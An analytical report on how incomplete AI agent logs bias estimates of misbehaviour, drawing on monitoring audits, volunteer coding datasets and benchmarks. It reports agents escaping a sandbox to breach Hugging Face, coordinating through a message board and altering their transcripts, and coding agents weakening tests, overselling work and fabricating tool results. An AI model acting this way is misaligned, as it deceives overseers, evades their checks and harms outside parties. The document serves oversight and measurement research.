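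The company next needs to find out where the 270,000 calls came from. The bill lists calls by access key, and 190,000 of them came from a data team that runs its own scripts. Another 50,000 were made during a few hours when the trace store was down. Nobody can explain the remaining 30,000. The company can configure the data team's scripts and attribute the outage to bad luck, but it needs to investigate the unexplained calls further because they could come from a stolen key or a forgotten agent.

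Coverage is lower here when counted in runs instead of calls. Suppose an ordinary run makes 20 model calls and a run of the data team's scripts makes only 5. The store then has 99,000 runs. It is missing 38,000 runs from the data team, plus about 4,000 from the outage and the unexplained calls if those were ordinary runs. The store therefore covers 99,000 of 141,000 runs, or 70%, compared with 88% of calls. Both percentages are correct, but anyone who wants to know how often a run goes wrong needs the one for runs, and a company that publishes "88% coverage" without a unit will mislead them.

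Logs that match the provider's bill perfectly can still be incomplete. The bill omits models run on the company's own hardware and employees' use of personal subscriptions. It also counts model calls but not the commands that follow them, so a trace can contain every model call and no tool outputs. The company could detect some of these gaps by comparing token counts, since a call billed at 40,000 input tokens should not have only 6,000 tokens of text in the store.

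### OpenAI's stated coverage and the outside estimate

In March 2026, OpenAI stated that less than 0.1% of its internal coding traffic went unmonitored. In October, *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) reported METR's estimate that about 10% of eligible Codex traffic went unmonitored from May to July.

The gap METR estimated is at least a hundred times as large as the one OpenAI stated, but both figures could be right. They cover different months, and coverage may have fallen in between. OpenAI's percentage is a share of all internal coding traffic, while METR's is a share of the Codex traffic that was eligible for monitoring. The percentages can also depend on how traffic is counted, because a few very long runs can make up a small share of sessions but a large share of tokens.

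According to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*, METR estimated in the same exercise that about 75% to 94% of OpenAI's internal agent traffic was eligible for monitoring, counting only models that match or exceed GPT-5.5. The other 6% to 25% was outside the system's scope. METR's estimate of a tenth applies to Codex, while this range applies to internal agents more generally, so the tenth can't simply be taken off the eligible share.

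The low and high estimates differ by 19 percentage points, even though the exercise was a pilot for giving outside researchers deep access to a company's internal systems. If researchers with that access can't estimate the total more precisely, a figure of 99.9% needs a clear statement of what it is a percentage of.

For May to July, METR's estimate is better evidence than OpenAI's March figure. A developer that reports its own coverage can subtract only the gaps it knows about, so its figure will tend to be too high. However, METR wrote in its report on the four companies that its work relies on strong relationships with them, which affected how hard it pushed back on redactions.

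Any such figure also goes out of date quickly. The Free Press Journal reports that in mid-August the median OpenAI researcher was using a little over $600 of agent time a day at customer prices. The October figure of $2,400 is nearly four times as much. If most of the growth came from new tools or new ways of running agents, the old percentage could be badly wrong within a quarter.

OpenAI has since claimed broader coverage, again in its own statements. According to The Tribune, by the end of October 2026 the company's monitoring covered all internal Codex traffic and every reinforcement learning run and evaluation with models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. For models that OpenAI rates above GPT-5.5 Thinking, it covered "most workloads", which could mean 55% or 99%.

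### Incidents that were already in the logs

A run that nobody monitored may still have been recorded, and its complete trace may stay in storage until somebody has a reason to open it.

OpenAI tested its expanded monitoring on the Hugging Face attack by running the new safeguards on a replay of the activity it had recorded in July. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert around 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they had breached Hugging Face. If so, OpenAI's records already contained enough to justify an alert more than a day before the breach, and better logging would have helped little unless someone read the logs in time.

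The replay is weaker evidence of how the system will handle the next incident, because OpenAI already knew what had happened in this one when it expanded the system. An incident in September was a fairer test. A model in training reached the live internet, and the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes. Business Today reports that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The response was fast, but a single success doesn't show how many other incidents the system missed.

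Searching old records also takes judgement. The outside investigators of the July attack received many of their transcripts only after OpenAI searched its existing records again for use of the message board. The first batch alone would have left out many of the agents, even though their activity had been logged.

The backlog may be large. Mother Jones, citing Axios, says OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models got past monitors or other safeguards. Most of the results are not public, and Axios's sources knew of no tangible harm. By the time of the report, OpenAI had published six cases of "unexpected or concerning behavior", some of which involved models making up data or covering up mistakes. Those six cases are far fewer than the incidents in the company's records.

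Late discovery also distorts comparisons over time. Suppose a developer knows of 12 incidents from June by the end of July. By the end of November, rereading June's traces has raised that count to 30, and the developer knows of 14 incidents from October. October looks much better than June, but the developer has had five months to study June's records and only one to study October's. After one month, the count was 12 for June and 14 for October, so October may be slightly worse. Even this comparison is fair only if the developer searched equally hard both times. Developers should therefore publish when they found each incident as well as when it happened.

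### What would settle the size of the gap

The simplest step would be for developers to publish three totals for each product and month: how much activity the meter counted, how much of it has a stored trace, and how much a judge examined. They could do this without publishing any conversations, but they would have to use one unit throughout and state which models and settings the totals include. OpenAI already meters its researchers' use of agents, so it could report what share of that $2,400 a day was spent on runs that its monitor examined.

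An auditor should then check the totals by drawing calls at random from the provider's billing records and looking for each one in the trace store and in the list of runs that the judge has read. A small sample would be enough to choose between claims as far apart as OpenAI's and METR's. If 10% of calls are missing, a random sample of 100 has about a 1 in 38,000 chance of containing none of them. If 0.1% are missing, the same sample will usually contain none, and will contain two or more less than 1% of the time.

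Measuring the gap more precisely requires a larger sample. If the auditor finds 92 of the 100 calls, the true coverage could plausibly be from 85% to 96%. With 920 out of 1,000, the range narrows to about 90% to 94%. The auditor should also sample each product separately, because a large product with good records can hide a small one with almost none. How much the missing runs could change a published rate of misbehaviour depends on what those runs were like, and must be calculated separately.

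Billing records won't help with local models or with agents on personal accounts. For these, a company could start a few hundred harmless test runs, on as many kinds of machine and setup as it can think of, and count how many reach the log store. This measures coverage only for the setups tested, but it would be a good way to find out, for example, that runs on Windows laptops never arrive.

The result will carry little weight with the public unless an outsider chooses the events. METR tentatively plans another assessment of internal AI use for late 2026, which could include such a check if the companies agree. Website owners could run one without an invitation to a developer's offices. If AI agents have visited an agency's website, the agency has its own server logs of those visits. It could pick 100 visits at random and ask the developer to produce the matching traces.

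## Whether the records that are kept differ from those that are lost

If a company loses the records of 6% of its agents' runs at random, it can ignore the loss when it estimates how often the agents fail. But if most of the lost runs crashed, the estimate may be badly wrong. The cause of the losses therefore matters at least as much as their number, though logs seldom include the cause.

### Why records go missing

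Statisticians classify missing data by what the loss depends on. Sometimes the loss is unrelated to how the system behaved. For example, if an expired certificate takes the trace store down for an hour, every run in that hour is lost. The remaining runs can be treated as a random sample, and their failure rate is correct apart from sampling error.

In other cases the loss is related to failure, but only through something the company has on record. Suppose half of a company's runs are on servers, where the export always works and 1% of runs fail. The other half are on laptops, where 4% fail and only half of the runs reach the store. The true failure rate is 2.5%, but the rate in the store is 2%, because laptops supply only a third of its traces. If the company knows how many runs came from each kind of machine, it can calculate the two rates separately and average them in proportion to those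 counts. Statisticians call such data "missing at random", which is a confusing name because the losses look random only within each kind of machine.

Missing records are hardest to correct for when the failure itself affects whether a record is kept. An agent that crashes its machine can destroy the spans still in memory, which record what it did just before the crash. A developer may delete an embarrassing session before anyone else sees it. Failures can also be overrepresented, as when customers send in transcripts only after something has gone wrong. Grouping the surviving runs by machine or team doesn't remove the bias, because failed and successful runs on the same machine have different chances of being kept.

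An analyst can't tell from the surviving traces alone which of these situations applies. The correction for laptops assumes that failed laptop runs were as likely to reach the store as successful ones. If failed runs were less likely to reach it, the laptop failure rate in the store would be below 4%, and the analyst couldn't tell from the stored traces that it was too low.

### The size of the error

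The error in a raw rate has an exact formula. For each run, let R be 1 if the company recorded the run and 0 if it did not, and let F be 1 if the run failed and 0 if it succeeded. The average of F is the true failure rate, p, and the average of R is the coverage, c. The product RF is 1 only for runs that failed and have a record, so the failure rate in the log is the average of RF divided by c. Subtracting the true rate gives the bias:

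bias = (average of RF − c × p) ÷ c = covariance of R and F ÷ c

The covariance between being recorded and failing is zero if the company records failed and successful runs at the same rate, negative if it loses a larger share of the failures, and positive if it loses a larger share of the successes. If the company records a share *a* of failed runs and a share *b* of successful ones, the covariance equals p(1 − p)(a − b), where p is the share of all runs that fail.

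Suppose 1% of runs fail, and the company records 60% of the failed runs and 95% of the others. Coverage is 0.01 × 0.60 + 0.99 × 0.95 = 94.65%. The covariance between failing and being recorded is 0.01 × 0.99 × (0.60 − 0.95) = −0.003465, and dividing by the coverage gives a bias of about −0.37 percentage points. The failure rate in the log is therefore about 0.63%, more than a third below the true rate, even though the log covers nearly 95% of runs.

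When failures are rare, the failure rate in the log is roughly the true rate multiplied by a/b, where a is the share of failed runs recorded and b is the share of other runs recorded. Overall coverage therefore hardly affects the bias. If 1% of a company's runs failed, and it recorded 6% of the failed runs and 9.5% of the others, the rate in the log would be 0.63%. A company that recorded a random tenth of its runs would have similar coverage but no sampling bias.

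Better logging can also make an agent look worse. If the company fixes its crash handling and starts recording 90% of failed runs, the failure rate in the log rises from 0.63% to 0.95%. A manager who looked only at the log would see the rate increase by half, although the agent had not changed.

### Weighting by inclusion probability

When a company discards traces by its own rule, it knows the probability that each run was kept and can correct for it. Suppose 100,000 runs include 1,000 with a visible error and 500 silent failures, where the agent reports success but did the job wrong. A tail-sampling rule keeps every visible error and a random 1% of the other runs. On average, the stored traces include 1,000 visible errors, 5 silent failures and 985 successful runs. Silent failures are a third of all failures but only about 0.5% of the stored ones. An engineer who used the stored traces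 to decide what to fix, without correcting for the sampling, would conclude that almost every failure produces an error message.

The correction weights each surviving run by 1 divided by its probability of being kept. A silent failure has a 1% chance of being kept, so it counts as 100 if kept and 0 if lost, which averages to 1. The 500 silent failures therefore contribute 500 on average, whatever traits they share.

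But the estimate for any single month can be far from the average. The number of survivors has a standard deviation of about 2.2, so the estimate has a standard error of about 220. The estimate will usually fall between 100 and 1,000, which is too wide a range to tell whether last month's software update helped. Keeping 10% of the rest would reduce the standard error to 67, but the store would grow from about 2,000 traces to nearly 11,000.

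A better rule needs less storage. Suppose the agent edits a test in 5,000 of the runs without a visible error, including 400 of the 500 silent failures. The company could keep 20% of those 5,000 runs and 1% of the others. This would add about 950 traces to the original store and halve the standard error, to about 107. The company would have to suspect test edits beforehand. If it is wrong about them, it wastes only some storage, because every other run still has a chance of being selected.

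Weighting can't correct for runs that had no chance of selection or whose selection probabilities are unknown. A company could correct the log with 94.65% coverage if it knew the selection probabilities of 60% and 95%, but the probability that a crash will destroy its own record isn't known.

### Sessions, turns and rows

Analysts can introduce a selection effect by sampling the wrong unit. Suppose that out of 100 sessions, 90 have one turn (a user's message and the agent's response) and 10 have 100 turns each. The long sessions are 10% of sessions but contain 1,000 of the 1,090 turns, or 92%. Anyone who picks turns at random and reads the session around each one will read mostly long sessions. If something goes wrong in 20% of long sessions and 1% of short ones, the true rate per session is 2.9%, but the rate in the sampled sessions will be about 18%.

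This is *length bias*, and it also occurs in samples that aren't drawn by turn. A reviewer who looks at whichever agents are running at noon will find too many long runs, because an eight-hour run is far more likely to be in progress at noon than a two-minute run. Limits on trace size have the opposite effect, because a judge can't finish reading long runs. An analyst who has sampled turns at random can correct for length bias by dividing each session's weight by its number of turns.

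During the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, the agents used a message board that held about 1.2 million rows. Wijk and colleagues found that 1,048,169 of these were fragments of 5,855 files, which the agents had cut up to fit the board. Files made up 87% of the rows but, counting each file once, less than a tenth of all messages and files. The investigators labelled each fragment with the number of pieces in its file so that they could weight it accordingly. They left files out when they drew random messages to test their coverage.

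### Bounds that need no assumptions

A company that knows its coverage but nothing about the missing runs can still put bounds on its true failure rate. Let c be the coverage and r the failure rate in the log. The true rate is at least cr, if none of the missing runs failed, and at most cr + 1 − c, if all of them did. With coverage of 94% and a failure rate of 1% in the log, the true rate is between 0.94% and 6.94%.

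The width of this range always equals the missing share, here 6 percentage points, so the bounds are most useful when coverage is very high. OpenAI puts its unmonitored traffic at under 0.1%, while METR puts it at about 10%. If both figures were shares of runs and the monitored runs had a failure rate of 1%, the true rate could be at most 1.1% using OpenAI's figure and about 10.9% using METR's.

It's very unlikely that every missing run failed, so a company may prefer to assume a limit on their failure rate. If the missing runs failed at most five times as often as the recorded ones, the upper bound in the 94% example drops from 6.94% to 1.24%. The company can also calculate how many of the missing runs would have to have failed for the true failure rate to be, say, 2%. The answer is nearly 18%, and somebody who knows how the runs went missing can judge whether that is plausible.

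Missing runs can fail more than five times as often as logged runs, so a multiple of five may not be cautious enough. In the earlier example, where the log had 60% of failed runs and 95% of the others, the missing runs failed 7.5% of the time, almost twelve times as often as the runs in the log. A moderate difference in recording rates can make failures much more common among the few missing runs than among the logged ones.

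### Coding sessions that developers agreed to share

Most public records of coding agents at work come from volunteers. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public code repositories. The developers had installed a tool from Entire.io that logs their agents' sessions and links them to *commits*, the saved changes in a project's history. Baumann and colleagues warn that these developers are early adopters who may differ from other users. The dataset also excludes anyone who works only on private code, so it leaves out a good deal of commercial software.

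How a session went can also affect whether it is recorded. Since the tool links its records to commits, a developer who gives up and commits nothing may leave no record. A language model scored the captured sessions for success on a scale from 0 to 100, and the average was 73.2. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if abandoned sessions made up 10% of the total and each scored zero, the average would be 65.9, and at 30% it would be 51.2. These are lower bounds of the kind described above. The upper bound at 30%, which assumes every abandoned session scored 100, is 81.2, but few developers abandon a session that deserves a perfect score. When the researchers read the 50 lowest-scoring sessions, they found that users had often interrupted the agent and ended the session before it delivered anything useful. Such sessions seem especially likely to end without a commit.

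Changes in who volunteers can look like changes in behaviour. The share of sessions in which an agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code rose from under 20% in February to over 50% in recent months. Developers may have started to delegate more, or the tool may have attracted people who already delegated heavily. Following the same developers through the whole period would help separate the two explanations.

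*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combines 5,785 SWE-chat sessions with 14,789 that the researchers found by searching GitHub for files created by SpecStory, a tool that saves agents' chat histories in the project folder. The second source adds other developers, but they can delete these files before publishing a project. The combined 20,574 sessions give more precise rates than either source alone, but still omit anything that developers chose not to publish.

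Filtering can exclude far more records than the original collection did. *RealSWE* (2026) took the first user request from each of 5,851 SWE-chat sessions to study how real users word their requests. In more than half of the sessions, an agent or a tool had produced the text recorded as the user's request. After filtering, 718 requests (12%) remained. The filter was clearly necessary, but the results describe developers who type their own requests and may not apply to those who have one agent write instructions for another.

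### How often coding agents mislead their users

Personal reports of bad behaviour by agents are even more selective. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt says the way he uses AI probably makes such behaviour more common and more visible. He often has agents work on their own for long periods on very difficult tasks whose results are hard to check. His experience shows that the behaviour occurs, but a developer who asks for short, easily tested edits might see much less of it.

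Greenblatt's observations inspired *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study published in August 2026 by Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab. It covers about 8,600 sessions from SWE-chat and from the lab's own coding work, and measures two behaviours. *Overselling* means giving the user a misleading picture of the work, for example by declaring an unfinished task done. *Monitor evasion* means weakening a check on the agent's work without the user's permission. The calendar agent's behaviour would probably count as both, since it disabled a test and then reported the bug fixed.

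Claude Fable, one of Anthropic's models, drafted the judges' instructions, and Transluce's researchers revised them after checking severe verdicts from 100 random sessions. Claude Opus 5 did the judging. A case counted as severe if the misconduct was blatant and persistent, showed evidence of malicious intent, or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going straight into live use. During the revisions, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol argued against each severe verdict and decided whether to overturn it. This check covered only cases already flagged as severe, so it could reveal false alarms but not missed cases.

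| Source of sessions | Severe monitor evasion | Severe overselling |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | 1.9% of 4,990 | 1.8% of 4,788 |
| Transluce's own work | 0.0% of 3,671 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

Transluce's summary figure of around 2% for each behaviour holds only for SWE-chat. Across all 8,600 sessions, each rate is about 1.1%, and that figure depends on how many of its own sessions Transluce included.

The same judge found about 95 severe cases of monitor evasion in SWE-chat and at most one in Transluce's own work, which is good evidence that it matters whose records one has. Transluce's staff may supervise their agents more closely, choose different models or work on projects with fewer formal checks. The study doesn't establish which of these explains the difference, and it gives a company little basis for estimating its own rate.

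A single developer accounts for almost half of the severe evasion cases in SWE-chat, possibly because that developer's projects had explicit code review rules for agents to break. Without those sessions, only about 50 severe cases would remain. The usual 95% interval around the 1.9% rate of severe cases runs from roughly 1.5% to 2.3%, but it treats sessions as independent. The real uncertainty is greater, because one person's decision to install the tool could have changed the rate substantially.

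Many other sessions involved no check that an agent could evade. These sessions lower the overall rate of severe evasion, but they are not evidence that agents respect checks. If they made up half of the sessions, the rate in the other half would be 3.8%.

The SWE-chat columns also have different totals. There are 4,990 sessions with a verdict on evasion and 4,788 with one on overselling, so at least 202 have the first but not the second. If the 4,788 sessions are all among the 4,990, the rate of severe overselling in the larger group is between 1.7% and 5.8%. The upper bound is three times the published rate, although only 4% of the sessions lack a verdict, and all of them would have to contain a severe case to reach it.

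Transluce also reports rates for individual models but warns that each model ran on a different, non-random subset of sessions, which makes comparisons between models unreliable. Suppose, as an invented example, that two models behave identically, with severe evasion in 4% of sessions on projects with strict review rules and 0.5% of sessions elsewhere. If 70% of model A's sessions are on strict projects but only 10% of model B's are, model A's overall rate will be 2.95%, more than three times model B's 0.85%.

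### Three rounds of evidence on the Hugging Face attack

Investigators rarely get to analyse a selected set of records and then a nearly complete set from the same events. Wijk and colleagues did so when they investigated the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI gave them more data during their first visit and again during their third.

| Visit (2026) | Transcripts | Entries from the message board | Estimated coverage |
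|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, later about 285 | About 150,000, later 1.2 million | Unknown |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | 1.2 million | Roughly 30% of messages about the attack |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 1.2 million | A bit over 90% of activity on the board |

After the first visit, the investigators reported that they couldn't draw confident conclusions, partly because they didn't know how OpenAI had put the datasets together. On the second visit, they drew 100 random messages from the board. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only 3 of those to the agent that wrote them. OpenAI searched the same transcripts more thoroughly and traced 6. It then repeated the test on about 300 messages concerning the attack and traced 25% of them. It estimated the true share at roughly 30%, since the search would have missed some matches.

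OpenAI's search for signs of the intrusion missed the agents that wrote more than two-thirds of the messages about it. A search for particular signs misses agents that didn't leave them.

The fuller data changed the investigators' account of events. After the second visit, they were still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' cooperation had been. With about 1,300 transcripts, they could build a partial database that linked messages to the agents that wrote and read them, and work out the order in which large joint projects developed. On the third visit, they learned that "PHASEONE", a word that appeared often on the board and that they had taken for a stage of a project, was usually the name of an agent that had been assigning work to many of the others. They also discovered that agents had altered small parts of some transcripts.

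The final set still had gaps. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 93 to the exact action and six only to the responsible agent. They couldn't trace the remaining one. Some transcripts ended before the agent had sent its last message. In other cases, the system had reset the agent's container, the closed environment it worked in, and wiped the recent part of the record. The investigators estimate that resets destroyed the records of 3% to 4% of what these agents did after they found the board. There is weak circumstantial evidence that the agents' own hacking triggered some of the resets. If so, part of the record is missing because of the behaviour the investigators were studying.

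The investigators note that one of their checks also had a selection problem. The transcripts lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. They tested this method by hiding known times and trying to recover them. The median error over about 139,000 attempts was 12 seconds, but known times tend to cluster, so most of the hidden times had another known time close by. Where agents rarely saw a clock, the estimates could be hours off, and the worst error in the test was about nine hours.

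They handled another exclusion well. The full dump of the board's storage area had about 20 million entries, and they worked only with the 1.2 million that began with the prefix agents used for messages. With an OpenAI researcher, they examined the remaining 18.8 million and concluded that these did not look like deliberate communication. Checking some of the excluded entries takes little effort, but few studies report doing so.

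The transcripts cover only agents that used the message board, which affects every rate calculated from them. About 700 of some 1,200 board users joined the attack, or 58%. Among 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, and 700 is at most a few per cent of them. The higher rates are useful for estimating how likely an agent is to join an attack once it meets others planning one. Estimating how often agents in such tests attack outsiders requires the total number of agents, along with transcripts from agents that never found the board.

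Even within the set, the investigators mainly read passages that AI agents had picked out for them. They found that these agents often adopted the point of view of the agent in the transcript, and they worry that the selected anecdotes give too charitable a picture. They also read some randomly selected passages themselves, which is one way to test for this.

### Recording a random sample in full

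A company could find out whether its log loses failures by randomly choosing a small share of runs before they start and recording everything about them through a separate system. That system should run outside the agent's machine so that a crash doesn't destroy the records. The company would then judge which of those runs failed and check which of them also appear in the ordinary log.

The fully recorded sample need not be large. Suppose again that 1% of runs fail, and that the ordinary log keeps 60% of failed runs and 95% of the others. Among 2,000 fully recorded runs, about 20 will have failed, and the ordinary log will contain about 12 of them. If it kept failed runs as reliably as others, it would contain about 19, and the chance of it containing 12 or fewer would be about three in a million. Comparing the overall failure rates in the full record and the ordinary log would be much less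 informative, because with 2,000 runs the difference between 1% and 0.63% could easily be chance.

If runs were not recorded at the time, the company can try to recover a random sample of them from the model provider's copies, the changed files or the people who started them. Suppose the log covers 94% of a very large number of runs and has a failure rate of 1%. The company investigates a random sample of 300 missing runs and finds that 15 (5%) failed. It then estimates the true rate as 0.94 × 1% + 0.06 × 5% = 1.24%, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.1% to 1.4%. Without the sample, it could say only that the rate was between 0.94% and 6.94%. The estimate is reliable only if the company chooses the 300 at random and pursues the ones that are hard to recover, because the 300 easiest to recover may again leave out the crashes.

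For volunteer datasets such as SWE-chat, the logging tool could count every session that starts, including those that never lead to a commit, and publish the total without their content. Researchers would then know the actual share of abandoned sessions instead of testing assumed shares of 10%, 20% and 30%. The count would still exclude developers who never installed the tool.

Comparing models fairly requires control over who uses which. A company whose developers have access to two models could randomly assign one to each new task. Both models would then get a similar mix of strict and lenient projects. If the company also recorded and judged their sessions in the same way, a lasting difference in their rates would have to come from the models.

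## Whether an incomplete trace changes the verdict on a run

A run with an incomplete trace still counts when the failure rate is calculated, unlike a run that was never logged, and the judge has to label it from what remains. Often the missing piece makes no difference. A coding agent's trace can lose the contents of five files the agent read without changing the verdict, but losing one edit can make misconduct look like a routine bug fix.

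### Cuts before and after the model reads the output

Suppose the calendar agent runs a test suite whose report is 60,000 characters long. The harness gives the model only the first 10,000 characters, and the one failure is near the end. The model receives only passing tests and tells the developer that all tests pass. The message is false, but it matches what the model received. Now suppose the harness gives the model the whole report, and the logging software shortens only the stored copy. This time the model received the failure, so the same message misrepresents what it received. In both cases, the log contains the same 10,000 characters and the same false message.

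A limit in the harness changes what the agent does, whether or not anyone keeps a log, while a limit in the logging software changes only what a judge can conclude. Raising the storage limit for logs therefore improves verdicts on the same agent, but raising the harness's limit may change how the agent behaves.

If the next model call's input contains an intact copy of the tool output, that copy will usually show which cut happened. A note at each cut, giving the original length and the program that made the cut, would remove the doubt and take up almost no storage.

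### Honest reports that look invented, and misconduct that disappears

Suppose an agent queries a database, gets 412 rows and reports that number to the user. If the query's output is missing from the stored trace, the judge sees a call with no result and a number with no visible source. A fabricated answer looks the same, and agents do fabricate answers. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) tested 13 agents on simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. The agents reported a tool's result when no tool had run in 0% to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model.

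Gurram's rule counts a run as fabricated if the agent received no tool output but its answer asserts a result anyway. Someone who applied this rule to a log with missing outputs would accuse honest agents of fabrication. Gurram could also see why the agents had received no output, which was a second reason to trust the verdicts. In 462 of the 469 proprietary-model runs with no tool call, the model had written its tool request and final answer in a single reply, and the harness ended the run without carrying out the request. The agents are several generations old, so the rates are weak evidence about current models.

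Misconduct can disappear from the record when a store keeps the beginning and end of a long trace and drops the middle. This is a natural way to save space, since it keeps the task and the result. Zhu and Pu did something similar to prepare 218 public traces for an experiment, cutting the middle out of long requests to fit a limit of 3,000 characters. If a store kept the first 30 and last 4 of the calendar run's 39 steps, it would lose steps 33 and 34, in which the agent weakened the test. A careful judge might still notice the test file in the list of changes at step 38, but couldn't tell what the edit had done.

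People make both kinds of error too. Gurram asked three annotators to mark 100 runs as correct or incorrect from short descriptions such as "Event deleted", which didn't include the values that the tools should have returned. All three agreed on 91 runs. Gurram then compared the majority's verdicts with those of a program that checks the agent's calls and arguments, and whether its answer matches what the right calls would return. The two disagreed on 18 of the 85 runs that the program could check. The recomputed tool outputs supported the program in 16 of the 18 and the annotators in none, with two unclear. In eight of the 18, the agent had run no tool and described a plausible result, which the annotators marked correct. In four others, it had rightly refused to book an occupied slot or cancel an event that didn't exist, and the annotators marked it wrong. Agreement among reviewers is therefore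 poor evidence of accuracy when they all lack the same information.

### What lost evidence does to a rate

Missed misbehaviour lowers a published rate, while wrong flags raise it. In a hypothetical set of 100,000 runs, 2,000 (2%) contain some misbehaviour. With complete traces, the judge catches 90% of the bad runs and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If the company loses the decisive part of the trace in 40% of the bad runs, the judge catches 90% of the remaining 60%, or 54% of all bad runs. In the last row of the table, missing tool outputs also make honest reports look invented, so the judge wrongly flags 3% of the other runs.

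| Records | Bad runs flagged | Other runs flagged | Share of all runs flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1,800 | 980 | 2.8% | 65% |
| Decisive part lost in 40% of bad runs | 1,080 | 980 | 2.1% | 52% |
| Same loss, and wrong flags rise to 3% | 1,080 | 2,940 | 4.0% | 27% |

The agents behaved the same way in all three rows. If wrong flags had risen to about 1.7% instead of 3%, the share flagged would have stayed at 2.8%. The company would then have had no sign of trouble, even though only 39% of its flags were right.

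A company can correct for a judge's errors if it knows them:

true rate = (share flagged − wrong-flag rate) ÷ (catch rate − wrong-flag rate)

For the last row, this gives (4.02 − 3) ÷ (54 − 3) = 2%, which is right. But companies are likely to measure their judge on clean, complete examples. With the error rates from complete traces (90% and 1%), the formula gives 1.2% for the second row and 3.4% for the third. The judge's error rates have to come from traces with the same gaps as those it will read in use.

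Losing the decisive part in 40% of bad runs, as in this example, would take a systematic cause, such as a size limit that removes long edits or a setting that drops tool arguments. A few randomly missing steps would not be enough. If a store independently records each of 100 steps 99% of the time, only 37% of traces will be complete (0.99¹⁰⁰), but if the misconduct is all in one step, the store will still have that step 99% of the time. Random gaps do far more damage to a claim that *nothing* went wrong in a run, since that requires all 100 steps.

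Gurram's study measured how a missing log changes the verdict. Its checking program scored 1,040 runs twice, first with the full log and then with only the final answer. It accepted 41.5% of the runs with the log and 49.4% without it. Every run that passes the full check also passes the answer-only check, so about one in six of the runs accepted without the log had failed the full check.

Language models did worse as judges. Gurram had seven models attempt the same tasks twice, once normally and once with the harness replacing one argument of the first tool call with a wrong but valid value, such as Manchester instead of London. Over 1,085 pairs of runs, the error rate measured by the checking program rose from 52.4% to 74.5%, an increase of 22.0 percentage points. A panel of three model judges, which compared each answer with the task description and did not use the executed calls, found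 an increase of only 2.5 points. GPT-4o-mini, judging alone, found an increase of 4.6 points.

The missing calls explain only part of the shrinkage. Gurram attributes it mainly to the panel marking about two-thirds of answers wrong in both conditions, which left few pairs in which the verdict changed. The judges also lacked the correct values, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the missing calls from the effect of a poor answer key.

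The panel's errors also distorted the comparison between models. It scored DeepSeek-V3 at 34.0% and Gemini-2.0-Flash at 29.4%, which makes them look about equally good. The checking program scored the same runs at 69.3% and 5.6%. Gemini-2.0-Flash had used no tool in 94% of its runs.

### Finding the step where a failure began

A judge often needs to know which step caused a failure as well as whether there was one. Zhu and Pu built TelemetrySuffBench, a benchmark, to find out which parts of a trace a judge needs to identify that step. In each of its synthetic workflows, a chain of components has to update one record, such as a ticket or an order. The planted fault is a valid reference to the wrong record. One component passes the reference on, a later step acts on it, and a final check detects the mismatch.

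One study sorted the contents of a trace into seven groups and hid selected groups from five frontier models. The table gives results for 144 faulty traces.

| What the models saw | Origins found, weakest to strongest result |
|---|---|
| Everything | 40.3–100% |
| Everything except decision content (which reference the component chose) | 0% |
| Everything except provenance (what each reference points to) | 9.0–66.0% |
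| Everything except links between steps | 56.2–100% |
| Everything except tool inputs, tool outputs and state changes | 81.2–100% |
| Everything except the values compared in the final check | 39.6–99.3% |
| Everything except error status | 41.0–100% |
| Only identity (which component acted), decisions, provenance and check values | 86.1–100% |
| The same, without identity | 5.6–61.8% |

A short trace with the right four groups of data was enough to find the origin of a failure, and extra data sometimes made this harder. Qwen 3.7 Max found 40.3% of origins with the full trace and at least twice as many with the tool data removed. All five models scored zero when given only tool data, check values and error status, which describe the effects of a failure.

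The zero for missing decision content is partly due to the test's design. Zhu and Pu built the faulty traces in pairs that differ only in where the wrong choice entered. When decision content is hidden, the two traces in a pair are identical, so no reader could expect to get more than half right. In a smaller test with a different kind of fault, GPT-5.6 Sol found 92% of the 25 fault origins with full traces and none without decision content.

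The small effect of hiding tool data also depends on the kind of fault. In this benchmark, the tools did as instructed, and the chosen reference had its own field. In most coding agents, the choice is the tool input. The calendar agent's decision to weaken the test appears in the arguments of an edit command, so a company that stopped logging arguments because of these results would lose the record of what its agents decided.

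Zhu and Pu also tested whether models notice when a trace lacks the evidence to answer a question. They used pairs of traces with different origins but identical visible contents, for which the only correct reply is that the evidence is insufficient. When the traces were sparse, every model declined to name a culprit. When the traces looked detailed, Claude Opus 5 still named one in 12.5% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.4%, GPT-5.5 in 87.5%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max in all of them. An instruction to rule out the alternatives first cut the rate to zero for Opus 5 and 13.9% for Sol, but Sol also declined more often when the trace did contain the answer (34.0% of cases, up from 24.3%). DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max did not improve.

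This result is worrying for production logs, which tend to be detailed but missing a few important things. A judge that must answer "misconduct" or "no misconduct" will give a confident label even when the trace supports neither.

A complete trace can be harder and more expensive to judge than a shortened one. In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) planted ten types of fault in five multi-agent applications and collected 275 traces. The median trace ran to about 108,000 tokens and the longest to about 638,000, more than most of the judge models could take in. They therefore wrote a compact version of each trace, with one line per span giving its duration, output size, count of identical calls and a short preview of the output. The strongest model, DeepSeek-v4-pro, named the right type of fault first in 24.8% of faulty compact traces and 21.6% of faulty raw ones.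 Judging all the compact traces cost $1.91, compared with $16.45 for the raw ones.

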